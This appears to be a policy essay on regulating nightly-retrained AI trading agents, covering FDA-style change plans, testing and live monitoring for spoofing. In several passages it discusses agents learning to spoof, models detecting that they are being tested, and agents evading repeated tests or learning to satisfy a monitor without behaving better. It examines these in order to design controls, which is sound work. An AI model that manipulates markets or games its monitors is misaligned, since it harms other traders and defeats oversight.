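Freezing a model may cost other investors money by widening spreads. Suppose that 10% of a market maker's trades are with people who correctly foresee a 10-cent price move. Averaged over all its trades, the market maker loses one cent a share to them, so to break even it has to quote at least one cent either side of its estimate, a spread of two cents. If better-informed traders account for 15% of its trades because its model is older, the spread has to be three cents. Competitors with newer models may keep the market's spread at two cents, in which case the firm with the frozen model will lose business instead. None of the studies above measured the effect on liquidity.

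Freezing probably does favour large firms, because a full test costs much the same however much money the agent makes. Let K be the cost of testing and approving one release, and E the edge in euros a month when the model is new. The monthly cost of testing and staleness together is roughly K/T + λET/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2K/(λE))

If a frozen model's edge halves every 12 months and each test costs €10,000, a firm with an edge of €100,000 a month should release a new version about every 1.9 months, and will lose about 11% of its edge to testing and staleness. A firm with an edge of €10,000 a month should release one about every 5.9 months and will lose about 32%. Hall observes that capital moves towards the best-performing traders, so the gap between the firms could widen over time.

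Slow approval adds to the disadvantage, because a version goes stale while it waits. If a model's edge halves every three months and a new version is released every three months, a firm that gets approval immediately loses 28% of its edge, and one that waits a month loses 43%. Dasari found that when retraining could not start until the previous version was in service, and getting it into service took longer than the planned interval between releases, the model got only about half its planned updates.

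Regulators could reduce this advantage or add to it. In April 2026 the AFM proposed applying more predictable and proportionate expectations to well-governed AI and examining opaque systems more closely. This would reward good controls, but a large firm can more easily afford the staff and documentation needed to demonstrate them. A small firm might do better to keep its trading rules simple enough to test cheaply, as long as its edge doesn't depend on a complex model.

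## Approving future changes in advance, as medical-device regulators do

Waiting for approval makes a frozen model more expensive, yet a trading firm could have described most of the updates it wants a year earlier. For example, the next 250 versions of the nightly agent will all come from the same training routine, run on newer data. Medical-device regulators handle changes like these by reviewing a written plan for future updates along with the product itself. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without applying again.

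### The FDA's problem with software that learns

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before anyone can sell them. A maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for software that keeps learning. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that such an algorithm could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. In practice makers kept their models fixed, and in December 2024 Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked".

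The FDA first suggested predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that would otherwise need a new application doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The FDA can attach conditions, such as performance requirements for each change.

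The section also limits gradual drift. Makers commonly bring a new device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. The U.S. Code lets the applicant use the older device only as it stood before any changes under its plan. A changed device can become a standard for others only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. Without this limit, a maker could alter a device step by step and then use the result as the standard for the next one. The same reasoning favours comparing a retrained agent with the tested baseline instead of the previous night's version.

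The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), asks for a plan with three parts, which the December 2024 edition explains at length. The guidance is not binding, but a maker has to follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

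### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends a few specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's intended use. Retraining on new data of the same type is a typical example. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether a person or the software will make each update. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous learning, but suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go.

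The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and check each change, from collecting data to releasing the new version. The maker has to keep the test data out of training and set the pass mark in advance. It compares the new version with the original device and the last modified one. If the new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

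The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, first one at a time and then together, because two harmless changes can cause harm when combined. The FDA expects that revising the plan will generally require a new application too, which stops a maker from lowering its own pass mark without FDA review.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), recommends the same structure to regulators elsewhere. It wants plans to be "focused and bounded", with pass marks that are quantitative and statistically sound. It also warns that a plan makes the first application more complex for both the maker and the regulator, so some of the work is done earlier rather than avoided.

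### One device, from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from a CT scan. The FDA authorised version 1 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the maker used the plan.

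Version 2 added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the targets the original device had met. A statistical test also had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more from version 1 in the share of patients classified correctly, both among those with the disease and among those without it.

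The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had validated version 1. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, against 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, against 188. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the evidence of improvement is weak. But the plan required only that version 2 not be much worse than version 1, and it passed easily.

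Staff of the device's maker, IMVARIA, helped write the study, which acknowledges that reusing the same patients is not an independent validation. The 10-point margin is wide. Version 1 detected 41% of the patients with the disease, so a version that detected 32% would still be within the margin. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, four 9-point drops would take detection from 41% to 5%. Holding every version to the original targets prevents this.

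### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had predetermined change control plans. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* put the total number of devices with such plans at around 107 by about mid-2025.

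*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), found that most makers of AI devices do not use such plans and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA recently refused to exempt some radiology software from its usual review, which *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets as support for the plans.

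Low uptake doesn't mean plans work badly, since a maker that expects no significant changes doesn't need one. But we can't tell from the number of plans how many updates makers have released under them, or whether those updates were safe. Fibresolve is one successful case, reported partly by the company that sells it.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. The provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that article 43(4) requires a new assessment after every "substantial modification", as defined in article 3(23). Changes that the provider set out in advance and the first assessment covered don't require a new one. However, the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about these changes, so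 it is unclear whether a sentence promising regular retraining would be enough.

The exception does not help the nightly agent directly, because algorithmic trading is not on the Act's high-risk list. Even for systems on the list, the main duties do not apply yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that an amendment this year made December 2027 the earliest date for the accuracy duties.

ESMA could still adopt the exception by amending its broad definition of a material change to exclude a retraining if the firm described it in advance, tested the whole routine and stayed within stated limits.

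### Related proposals in finance

Trading firms already face the problem that such a plan would solve. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) calls it "highly burdensome" to scrutinise and approve frequent, legitimate changes to algorithms, and suggests that automated checks might replace some human approvers.

More recent work on AI agents in finance tends to recommend approval after a change. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) recommends that developers test every material change to an approved system of agents, and that risk and compliance staff approve it. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes renewing an agent's authorisation when its model changes, because a new release can produce a different decision in the same case. Approving each change would suit a supplier's occasional updates, but with nightly retraining it would again require the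 250 approvals a year.

*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a working system for approving changes to an agent that does financial research but doesn't trade. A program proposes one change at a time, reruns 18 questions and keeps the change only if the result satisfies a rule written in advance. When the aim was to cut costs, the program accepted a cheaper model for retrieving documents, which lowered the cost of a run from $31.79 to $13.90. It later rejected a prompt edit that saved only 4%. A firm could run a system like this every night, but this one compares each version only with the one before it, so it could miss slow drift.

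The sample plan below adapts the FDA's template to the running example. It does not come from any of these works, and its limits are invented.

### A sample plan for the nightly agent

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | One refit after each close, on the last 60 trading days, with the same inputs, network, list of actions and reward |
| Changes that need new approval | New order types, venues or stocks; any change to the reward; higher caps on order size; learning during the trading day |
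| Nightly test | The new version and the tested baseline each trade for a simulated day in a market that reacts to their orders. The training program has no access to the test scenarios |
| Limit on drift | If the weighted distance from the baseline exceeds 0.05, the version needs the full tests and a person's approval |
| Limit on conduct | If the version makes more than 130 suspicious cancellations in the simulated day, against 100 for the baseline, the firm rejects it |
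| After a rejection | The last accepted version trades the next day. After three rejections in a row, retraining stops until staff find the cause |
| Rollback | Staff can restore the whole baseline system within minutes, or stop the agent with the kill function |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |

The reward needs protection because an engineer can relax the inventory penalty by editing a single number, and the findings of Cartea and colleagues suggest that this edit could matter more than months of weight updates. The reward should include a penalty for spoofing, and each refit should include some of the baseline's original training material.

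The rule about three rejections deals with a problem that a device maker with one new version hardly has. When the firm rejects a version and retrains the next night, the agent in effect takes the test again. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of manipulative versions, and the agent has learned to spoof. If each night's result is independent, the chance that at least one spoofing version passes within 60 nights is

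1 − (0.95)^60 ≈ 95%

If retraining stops after three rejections, the chance falls to about 14%. Real results would not be independent, because consecutive versions are similar and the test may miss the same trick each time. Even so, the firm should not keep retraining until a version passes.

If a version spoofs for two days before anyone notices, its profitable orders stay in the training data for 60 trading days, and a later refit could learn the pattern again even after the firm restores the old weights. To roll back fully, the firm also has to remove those orders and any notes the agent made about them. The baseline may be too old to quote sensibly, in which case the agent should stop trading.

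For the impact assessment, the firm has to consider one change repeated about 125 times before the plan expires. To leave a margin, it could simulate a full year of nightly refits with all the limits in force, and repeat this 200 times. If no spoofing version got through in any of the 200 simulated years, the firm could be 95% confident that the true risk was below about 1.5% a year, provided the simulated market was realistic. This would take 50,000 refits, which at ten minutes each would occupy one machine for 347 days, or 100 machines for three and a half days.

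### How trading differs from medicine

The FDA's pass marks don't transfer to trading. A device maker tests whether a new version diagnoses patients about as well as the old one, and a good result for the maker is also good for the patient. Profit, the obvious equivalent for a trading firm, is a poor test because a version that spoofs might earn more than one that doesn't, at other traders' expense. The pass mark therefore has to measure conduct, and the people who set it should not be paid from the agent's profits.

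A trading agent's conduct is also harder to score than a diagnosis. Fibresolve's testers had an agreed diagnosis for every patient, and surgical tissue samples supported it for 94.7% of them. Testers of a trading agent have no such reference for judging whether a large bid misleads anyone.

The most serious difference is that other traders change their strategies in response to the agent, so a test market that was realistic in January may be out of date by June. A program that reads lung scans does not change patients' lungs, so the same 300 scans can test next year's version. Approval for a trading agent therefore cannot be open-ended, which is why the sample plan expires. The template also fails for an agent that learns online with full control over its orders, because each new version trades before anyone can test it. A plan could still cover online learning in a forecasting model that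 feeds a frozen policy.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the FDA's plan, which sets the boundaries of acceptable change instead of requiring a review of every modification. It also notes that most authorised devices are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess. A market maker in one stock is narrow in this sense, but an agent built on a general language model is not. The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA suggests in that paper that makers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, and asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another.

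Trading firms also have less reason than device makers to write a plan. Each planned change saves a device maker an application, but trading firms in Europe and the United States mostly approve their own algorithms. A regulator could give them a different incentive by accepting retraining within an approved plan as compliance with the duty to re-test. Firms would then no longer risk a dispute over whether last night's retraining was material. India's rules for retail algorithms are closer to the medical model, so an approved plan there could save applications.

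Trading firms would need to keep more of their plans secret than device makers do, but the plans could still work. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, though makers can withhold trade secrets. A trading firm could not safely publish that much, because a rival that knew when the agent retrains and on what data could place orders to influence what it learns. A confidential filing would avoid this. The reviewer could work from the agent's reward, its list of actions and the test results, and would not need the power to demand source code, which helped to defeat Regulation AT. The public could not examine the plan, but the regulator could still publish how many versions firms released and rejected.

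### Who could approve a plan

A financial regulator could keep a firm's plan confidential, compare it with other firms' plans and penalise departures from it. The regulator would need staff who can judge whether a simulated market is realistic, and it would face the complex first applications that IMDRF warns about. It might also hesitate to prosecute manipulation by an agent whose plan it had approved. The approval should therefore cover only the duty to re-test, and give the firm no defence if the agent manipulates the market.

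An exchange has the detailed order data needed to build a good simulator, and India's exchanges already test retail algorithms. But an exchange observes only its own market, so it could miss an agent that places a false bid there to get a better price elsewhere. The exchange also earns fees from active market makers, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

An independent auditor could supply the specialists that a regulator lacks. But if firms choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who rejects many plans may lose clients.

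For the agent in the example, the exchange could supply the data, an auditor appointed by the regulator could run the simulated years at the firm's expense, and the regulator could make the decision. Doing this for every model that affects an order would be too much work. The regulator could reserve the process for agents that choose their own orders, which are still rare, and let firms approve their own plans for models that only forecast prices.

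## Testing each retrained version before it trades

A plan for approving changes in advance works only as well as the test each new version must pass. For an agent that chooses its own orders, a full re-test would have four stages. First, the new version runs through a fixed set of scenarios. Second, it trades in a simulated market whose traders react to it. Third, it follows the live market without sending orders, which is called shadow running. Finally, it trades for real under tight limits.

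Trading firms already use simulations and small live trials, mostly to find faults. The FCA's 2025 review found that some firms' tests focused more on whether an algorithm worked properly than on its conduct in the market. An algorithm that spoofs without malfunctioning could pass such tests. ESMA says firms must also test their algorithms to avoid "facilitating abusive practices".

### Fixed scenarios

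Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For the nightly agent, each test scenario would set up an order book, a holding of shares and the agent's own outstanding orders. One scenario might give the agent 5,000 shares to sell and a large bid resting just below the market price, then have another trader buy the shares. An agent that isn't manipulating the market might sometimes cancel the bid at that point, so the new version would fail if it cancelled far more often than the tested baseline.

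Because the testers place the bid themselves, they can test the cancellation even if the agent has never placed such a bid in live trading. The scenarios stay the same every night, so they are good at catching a broken training run or a restraint the agent has forgotten, but they can't catch a trick that no scenario covers.

Scenario tests can also miss failures in conditions slightly different from those tested. An agent might behave well when the spread is four cents and badly when it is five. Hall recommends creating stress tests with adversarial techniques, because managers can't rely on neural networks "behaving in a smooth manner". A search program can vary the spread, the agent's holding and the length of the queues until it finds a combination that makes the agent misbehave.

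### A simulated market that reacts

Recorded prices don't respond to a false bid, so the second stage needs simulated traders who do. This is the only stage where a spoof can succeed without harming anyone, but the result depends on which traders are simulated. In Byrd's market, for example, the agent would have had almost nobody to deceive without the ten traders who read the order book.

Simulators built from real data can have similar gaps. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) models four US shares that trade at around $30. In its basic simulator, the chance of each kind of order, cancellation or trade depends on the spread and on the balance of shares between the best bid and the best ask. The simulated traders respond to a large false bid at the best price because it changes that balance, but not to one a cent lower, which changes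 neither the balance nor the spread. The paper adds a reaction to past trades, but a bid that never trades doesn't trigger it. The seller who bid €9.99 when the best bid was €10.00 would have gained nothing in this market. A tester could still count her cancelled bids, but wouldn't see the effect that made them profitable.

Neural networks that generate streams of orders can exaggerate how far trades move prices. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on five Nasdaq stocks by inserting a series of 100 purchases or sales and measuring how far the price moved. All five networks responded, but for the chip maker AMD the effect was four to seventeen times as strong as in real markets. Real prices reverse about a third of such a move soon after the trading stops, but the networks showed no credible sign of this.

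A test in such a market would overstate the profit from pushing a price up and selling at the top. Nigmatulin and colleagues inserted only orders that trade at once, so their results don't show how the networks would respond to a large bid that the agent later cancels. They also found that the simulators with the most realistic-looking data did not reliably react most realistically, so a firm can't choose a simulator by how its data looks. The firm should first run a known spoofer in the simulated market, as Byrd did, and confirm that spoofing is profitable there. If it isn't, a clean result is little evidence that the new version won't spoof in a real market.

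The simulations should include both calm and turbulent days. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained profited from manipulation at intermediate volatility but not at high volatility, so a test on turbulent days alone could have made it look harmless. Hall worries about an agent that has learned to profit from instability but shows no sign of it until a shock arrives, which a test on calm days alone could miss. He also wants firms to test agents in sandboxes alongside other learning agents, which matters if rival agents can learn harmful behavior from each other.

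### Shadow running and limited release

In shadow running, the new version receives live market data and its orders go to a log instead of the exchange. The firm can check whether the new version misreads the data or would place many more large bids than the version now trading, but not whether those bids would mislead other traders, who never see them.

The firm also has to guess which of the logged orders would have traded. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests an algorithm on recorded data and simulates fills by assuming that the algorithm's orders do not affect the market. It calls this assumption mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%. For a spoof the assumption fails at any percentage, since a false bid works only by affecting the market. If the live version has begun to spoof, its false bids are also in the data, and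 the shadow version reacts to them as other traders would.

Another difficulty is that agents built on language models may be able to tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could tell tests from real use well above chance, and that the newest model in each closed-source family did so best. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models behave much the same after saying they are being tested. Shadow running at least gives such a model fewer clues, because the market data are real.

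Limited release is the first stage in which real traders react to the algorithm. Article 8 of RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it sends orders to. In a recital explaining the rule, the European Commission asks for "cautious limits" and more intensive monitoring. But article 8 mentions only deployment, whereas article 5 also covers substantial updates, so a firm could argue that the limits it set for the first version are enough for every later one.

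The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly, in phases, and examined small pilot trades closely. This works well for finding malfunctions, but the caps that limit harm during a pilot can also hide manipulation. A false bid has to be large enough to shift the balance of the order book, and Byrd found that smaller spoofing orders provoked less reaction and earned less. An agent might quote honestly under a cap of 500 shares and start spoofing when the cap rises to 10,000. Limiting the agent to one venue likewise prevents it from placing a false bid on one exchange to help a sale on another. A cap on the number of instruments makes no difference to a market maker in one stock.

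Any spoofing during a limited release would also be real manipulation at other traders' expense. The firm should use this stage to confirm the earlier stages' findings rather than rely on it to discover whether the agent manipulates.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose each trial starts from a typical moment in the agent's trading and runs long enough to show whether it spoofs. If the agent spoofs with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no spoofing in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

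(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without spoofing, the firm can be 95% confident only that the agent spoofs in less than 0.1% of cases. If the agent makes 20,000 decisions a day, it could still spoof almost 20 times a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 60,000 trials without spoofing.

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by starting them at moments when spoofing would be profitable. If there are 100 such moments a day, 3,000 trials with no spoofing put an upper limit on its rate at those moments of about once every ten days. The firm has to identify the right moments, because these trials provide no evidence about any others.

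Independent trials are hard to obtain because trials based on the same trading day share its prices and news. Nigmatulin and colleagues therefore treat days, not runs, as the independent unit in their measurements. When they used fewer than five days, their confidence intervals were often narrower than those from the full sample of 20 days, but contained the full-sample result only 40% to 68% of the time. In the worst case, where the agent's conduct depends entirely on the kind of day, 3,000 trials from 20 days provide only as much evidence as 20 independent trials. The firm could then conclude only that the agent spoofs on no more than about 14% of days.

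The risk also builds up over a year of retraining. Suppose 2% of retrained versions are manipulative and the test misses a fifth of those. Each night there is a 0.4% chance that a bad version passes, and if the nights are independent, the chance that at least one goes live in 250 retrainings is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)^250 ≈ 63%

To reduce this to 5%, the test would have to catch about 99% of bad versions. Successive versions resemble one another, so the failures would probably cluster. The average would still be one bad version a year, but that might mean ten bad days in a row once a decade.

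Those inputs are invented, and a firm would find it hard to measure its own. It could build 50 manipulative versions and see how many pass the tests. If ten did, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 34%. If 2% of retrained versions were manipulative, the chance of at least one going live in a year could then be between 39% and 82%. Versions that staff build for this exercise may also be easier to catch than those that retraining produces.

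### How a test wears out

A firm that uses the same test every night selects for versions that pass it. Suppose four-fifths of manipulative versions cancel their false bids within a second, which the test always detects, and the rest wait longer, which it always misses. After each failure, the developers adjust the reward or the training settings. If these repairs prevent nine-tenths of the fast cancellers but none of the slow ones, the share of bad versions falls from 2% to 0.56%. Slow cancellers still make up 0.4% of all versions, so as many bad versions go live as before, even though the drop in failures looks like progress. The test now misses 71% of the bad versions, up from 20%. If some repairs teach the agent to wait longer before cancelling, more bad versions will go live than at the start.

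Test scenarios also leak into training. Engineers sometimes add a scenario that the agent failed to its training material, with a penalty for spoofing. This is a reasonable repair, but if the next version passes, it may have learned to avoid spoofing only in that scenario. Less obviously, testers may build a scenario from a recent trading day that is among the 60 days the nightly agent has just trained on.

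The usual remedy is to keep some test scenarios hidden from the developers and out of the training data. Nigmatulin and colleagues, for example, trained their networks on data up to December 2025 and tested them on data from January 2026. If our firm reserved 12 of every 60 days for testing, it would lose a fifth of its training data. It could test on older days instead, but they would represent an older market.

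Held-out scenarios also become less useful with reuse, because developers learn something from every pass or failure. If the firm used 3,000 trials a night and retired each one after ten nights, it would need 300 new ones every night, or 75,000 a year. A program could generate them by varying prices and holdings, but variations on a single theme are far from independent, and people would have to devise new themes. Each time the scenarios change, the firm also has to run the baseline on the new set, or it can't tell a worse agent from a harder test.

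The simulated market needs updating as well. Noble and colleagues found that the probabilities of different order-book events were stable from one six-month period to the next, but the time between events changed. Some firms in the FCA's review quickly added new episodes of market stress to their test data.

Hall says testing must be ongoing, in case forgetting or opponent shaping has changed how an agent responds to the market. A firm that freezes its agent for three months should still retest it when updating the simulated traders. The frozen agent can't forget anything, but its rivals may have learned to trade differently.

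### Keeping pace with retraining

A firm with enough processors could finish these tests overnight. In Nigmatulin and colleagues' tests, simulating about 40,000 order-book messages took roughly four seconds with simple statistical models, 39 to 54 seconds with three of the neural networks, and 12 minutes with the two that take in more of the recent past. On one processor, 3,000 runs would therefore take a little over three hours with the statistical models, up to 45 hours with the three faster networks, and 25 days with the two slower ones. If the firm has 15 hours between the close and the next open, 40 processors are enough even for the slowest simulators, or 80 if it also runs the baseline.

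Shadow running and limited release need an open market, so the firm can't do them overnight, but it could stagger them. A version trained after Monday's close would run in shadow on Tuesday, trade under tight caps on Wednesday and take over on Thursday. A new version would still take over every day, two days later than it does now. If the agent's edge halves every three months, this delay reduces it by about 2%, and if it halves every month, by about 6%. Two versions would be sending orders at once, so the firm would have to stop them from trading with each other. One day in each stage also provides very little evidence, and each extra day of testing would make the agent more out of date.

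An agent that learns continuously changes faster than a firm can fully re-test it. If the firm tested hourly snapshots, it would only learn what the agent was like some hours earlier.

A tiered test would reduce the testing needed for the nightly agent. The firm could run the fixed scenarios and 300 simulated trials every night, and reserve all four stages for one version a week and any version that has changed unusually. If all 300 trials are clean, the upper limit on the spoofing rate is 1%, or 200 spoofs a day, compared with 20 under the full test. If the lighter test misses half of the manipulative versions, an average of 2.2 would go live each year instead of 1.

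How much the weekly test helps depends on how manipulation arises. If bad versions appear at random and are replaced by good ones at the next retraining, a weekly test will usually miss them. If the agent drifts into spoofing and keeps doing it, the weekly test has a good chance of catching within days what the nightly test keeps missing. Persistent drift is more likely because the agent retrains on its own profits, and this favours the tiered test. However, a bad version from a single broken training run could still trade for a day before anyone noticed.

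## Monitoring live behaviour as a condition of continued use

Tests before release will let some manipulative versions through, and they can't catch an agent whose conduct becomes manipulative because other traders have changed their behaviour. Firms in the EU and the UK must therefore also monitor their algorithms during trading. Under the present rules, an algorithm keeps trading after an alert until someone decides to stop it. Under a stricter duty, an agent would lose its permission to trade when its conduct left the range in which the firm had tested it.

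### What firms must already do

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. The trader in charge of the algorithm has to do this, and so does the risk management function or another independent control function. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a process for responding quickly, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

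Article 13 requires automated surveillance of all the firm's orders and trades for signs of manipulation. At least once a year, the firm must review whether the system still suits its trading and keeps false alarms and missed cases low. The deadline for alerts is much looser than under article 16: the start of the next trading day, or the end of it if part of the process is manual.

Under this timetable, if an agent that is retrained every night spoofs on Monday, it will learn from the profit that night, before anyone reads the alert on Tuesday morning. The firm could avoid this by running its surveillance before the training job and keeping flagged orders out of the training data until someone has reviewed them, but RTS 6 doesn't require that sequence.

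Article 12 requires a kill function: the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every venue it trades on. It must also be able to identify which algorithm sent each order, so it can stop one agent and leave the others running.

Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires firms to report suspicious orders and trades to the regulator without delay, even if the orders were never executed. ESMA interprets this duty as covering firms that trade with their own money, so the firm in the running example would have to report its own agent. The duty begins when a firm reasonably suspects abuse, which gives it some reason not to monitor its trading too closely.

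Surveillance matters more than these rules might suggest, because it may be the first serious check for spoofing at the firms where the FCA found that conduct got more attention after the trades than in testing. At those firms, an alert may reach compliance staff who lack the technical knowledge to judge it.

### A permission that lapses

Under the proposed duty, the firm would write down a tested range for several measures of the agent's conduct before release. If the agent left that range, its permission to trade would lapse automatically, and someone would have to justify restarting it. As with other design duties, a regulator could enforce this one without proving intent.

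An automatic lapse also suits the speed of these systems. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), doubted that firms could realistically keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Under the proposed duty, people would deal only with the exceptions.

The duty depends on judging an agent by its orders. FMSB supports this approach for complex models, arguing that a firm can assess a model's results even when it can't explain them. For example, a firm may not know why a model forecast a price rise, but it can check later whether the price rose. The argument is weaker for manipulation, because the price record doesn't show whether a large bid that the agent cancelled was honest. The firm therefore needs measures that separate honest from dishonest cancellations as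 well as possible.

FMSB also wants controls to become more independent as an agent gains autonomy, and warns that the risks would change if firms put AI inside the control layer. The monitor should therefore run on separate software, and the agent's developers shouldn't be able to change the monitor's settings. An agent trained against a monitor may learn to pass the monitor's checks without behaving any better.

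### What to measure

The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders an agent sends for each trade it makes. EU exchanges already calculate a version of it for their members, so using it takes little extra work, but it is too coarse to detect spoofing. Suppose the nightly agent sends 20,000 orders a day and makes 1,000 trades, a ratio of 20. Adding 100 false bids raises the ratio to 20.1, which ordinary daily variation would hide. The ratio is better at detecting a fault that floods the exchange with messages.

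A more useful measure is the count of suspicious cancellations used in the tests before release. A cancellation is suspicious when the agent cancels a large order close to a trade on the opposite side. Using the same count in live monitoring makes live results easier to compare with test results.

A third measure, price reversal, is the change in price after a cancellation. If a false bid was holding the price up, the price should fall back once the bid disappears. This comes closer than the other measures to showing that an order misled someone, but it is noisy. If removing a false bid lowers the price by 0.2 cents on average over the next ten seconds, while random movements have a standard deviation of 2 cents, the firm needs about 400 cancellations before the effect is twice its standard error. That takes four days at 100 cancellations a day.

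Prices also fall after honest cancellations, because a market maker withdraws a bid when it expects a fall. The firm should therefore compare the agent's average reversal with the tested baseline's, not with zero. Even then, an agent that has become better at predicting falls will look more suspicious, so price reversal is probably more useful for investigating an alarm than for triggering one.

### Setting the range

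The firm can first estimate the range by running the baseline through many simulated days. It then needs to correct the estimate using orders from the baseline's first weeks of live trading, after staff have checked them by hand. The range has to be based only on the baseline's behaviour, because a range recalculated from recent weeks would shift with the agent as it drifted.

A single range for all market conditions would work badly. Suppose the baseline makes 100 suspicious cancellations on an average calm day, with a standard deviation of 25, and 220 on an average volatile day, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 200 is then four standard deviations too high on a calm day and slightly below average on a volatile one. The firm can allow for this by expressing each day's count as

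z = (count − mean) / standard deviation

using the mean and standard deviation for that kind of day.

This adjustment prevents many false alarms, but it also makes spoofing harder to detect in volatile markets. Fifty extra false bids are two standard deviations on a calm day and only one on a volatile day. The incentive to spoof also tends to be stronger in volatile markets, because spreads tend to widen and Cartea and colleagues found that spoofing becomes the best strategy more often as they do.

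### Detecting a lasting change

The simplest alarm goes off when one day's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is 175 on a calm day. It misses an agent that stays moderately high for weeks. The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, was designed for such changes, and factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment. It keeps a running total:

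S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The alarm sounds when the running total S_t exceeds h. Subtracting the allowance k every day tends to bring the total back to zero when variation is ordinary, while a lasting rise makes it grow. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Here are six invented calm days for the nightly agent:

| Day | Suspicious cancellations | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0.4 | 0 |
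| 2 | 130 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 125 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 150 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 140 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 155 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off on the sixth day, although no single day's figure came near 175. The reviewer can also use the total to estimate when the change began, because a lasting rise usually starts just after the last day on which S was zero. Here S was last zero on day 1, so the reviewer should start with the version that traded on day 2.

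A standard approximation gives the average number of observations before an alarm. Let Δ be the size of the shift in standard deviations minus k, and let b = h + 1.166. Then

average wait ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

For a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the rule takes about 10 observations to raise an alarm. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the rule gives a false alarm about every 938 observations.

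Statistical tables often give 465 for the same settings because they assume a second running total to detect falls. The second total is worth having because an agent can lower the count while still placing false bids. If the firm counts only cancellations within one second, the count will fall when the agent starts waiting 1.1 seconds before cancelling. With both totals, a firm that takes one reading a day from each of 500 algorithms should expect 500/465, or about one false alarm a day. Each additional measure would add roughly one more a day.

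These figures assume the firm knows the true standard deviation and that each day is independent of the last. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the firm's estimate, false alarms occur about four times as often. An estimate from 60 days of data has a standard error of about 9%, so an error that large is unlikely but possible. Unusual conditions also tend to last for several days, which makes false alarms more frequent and clusters them.

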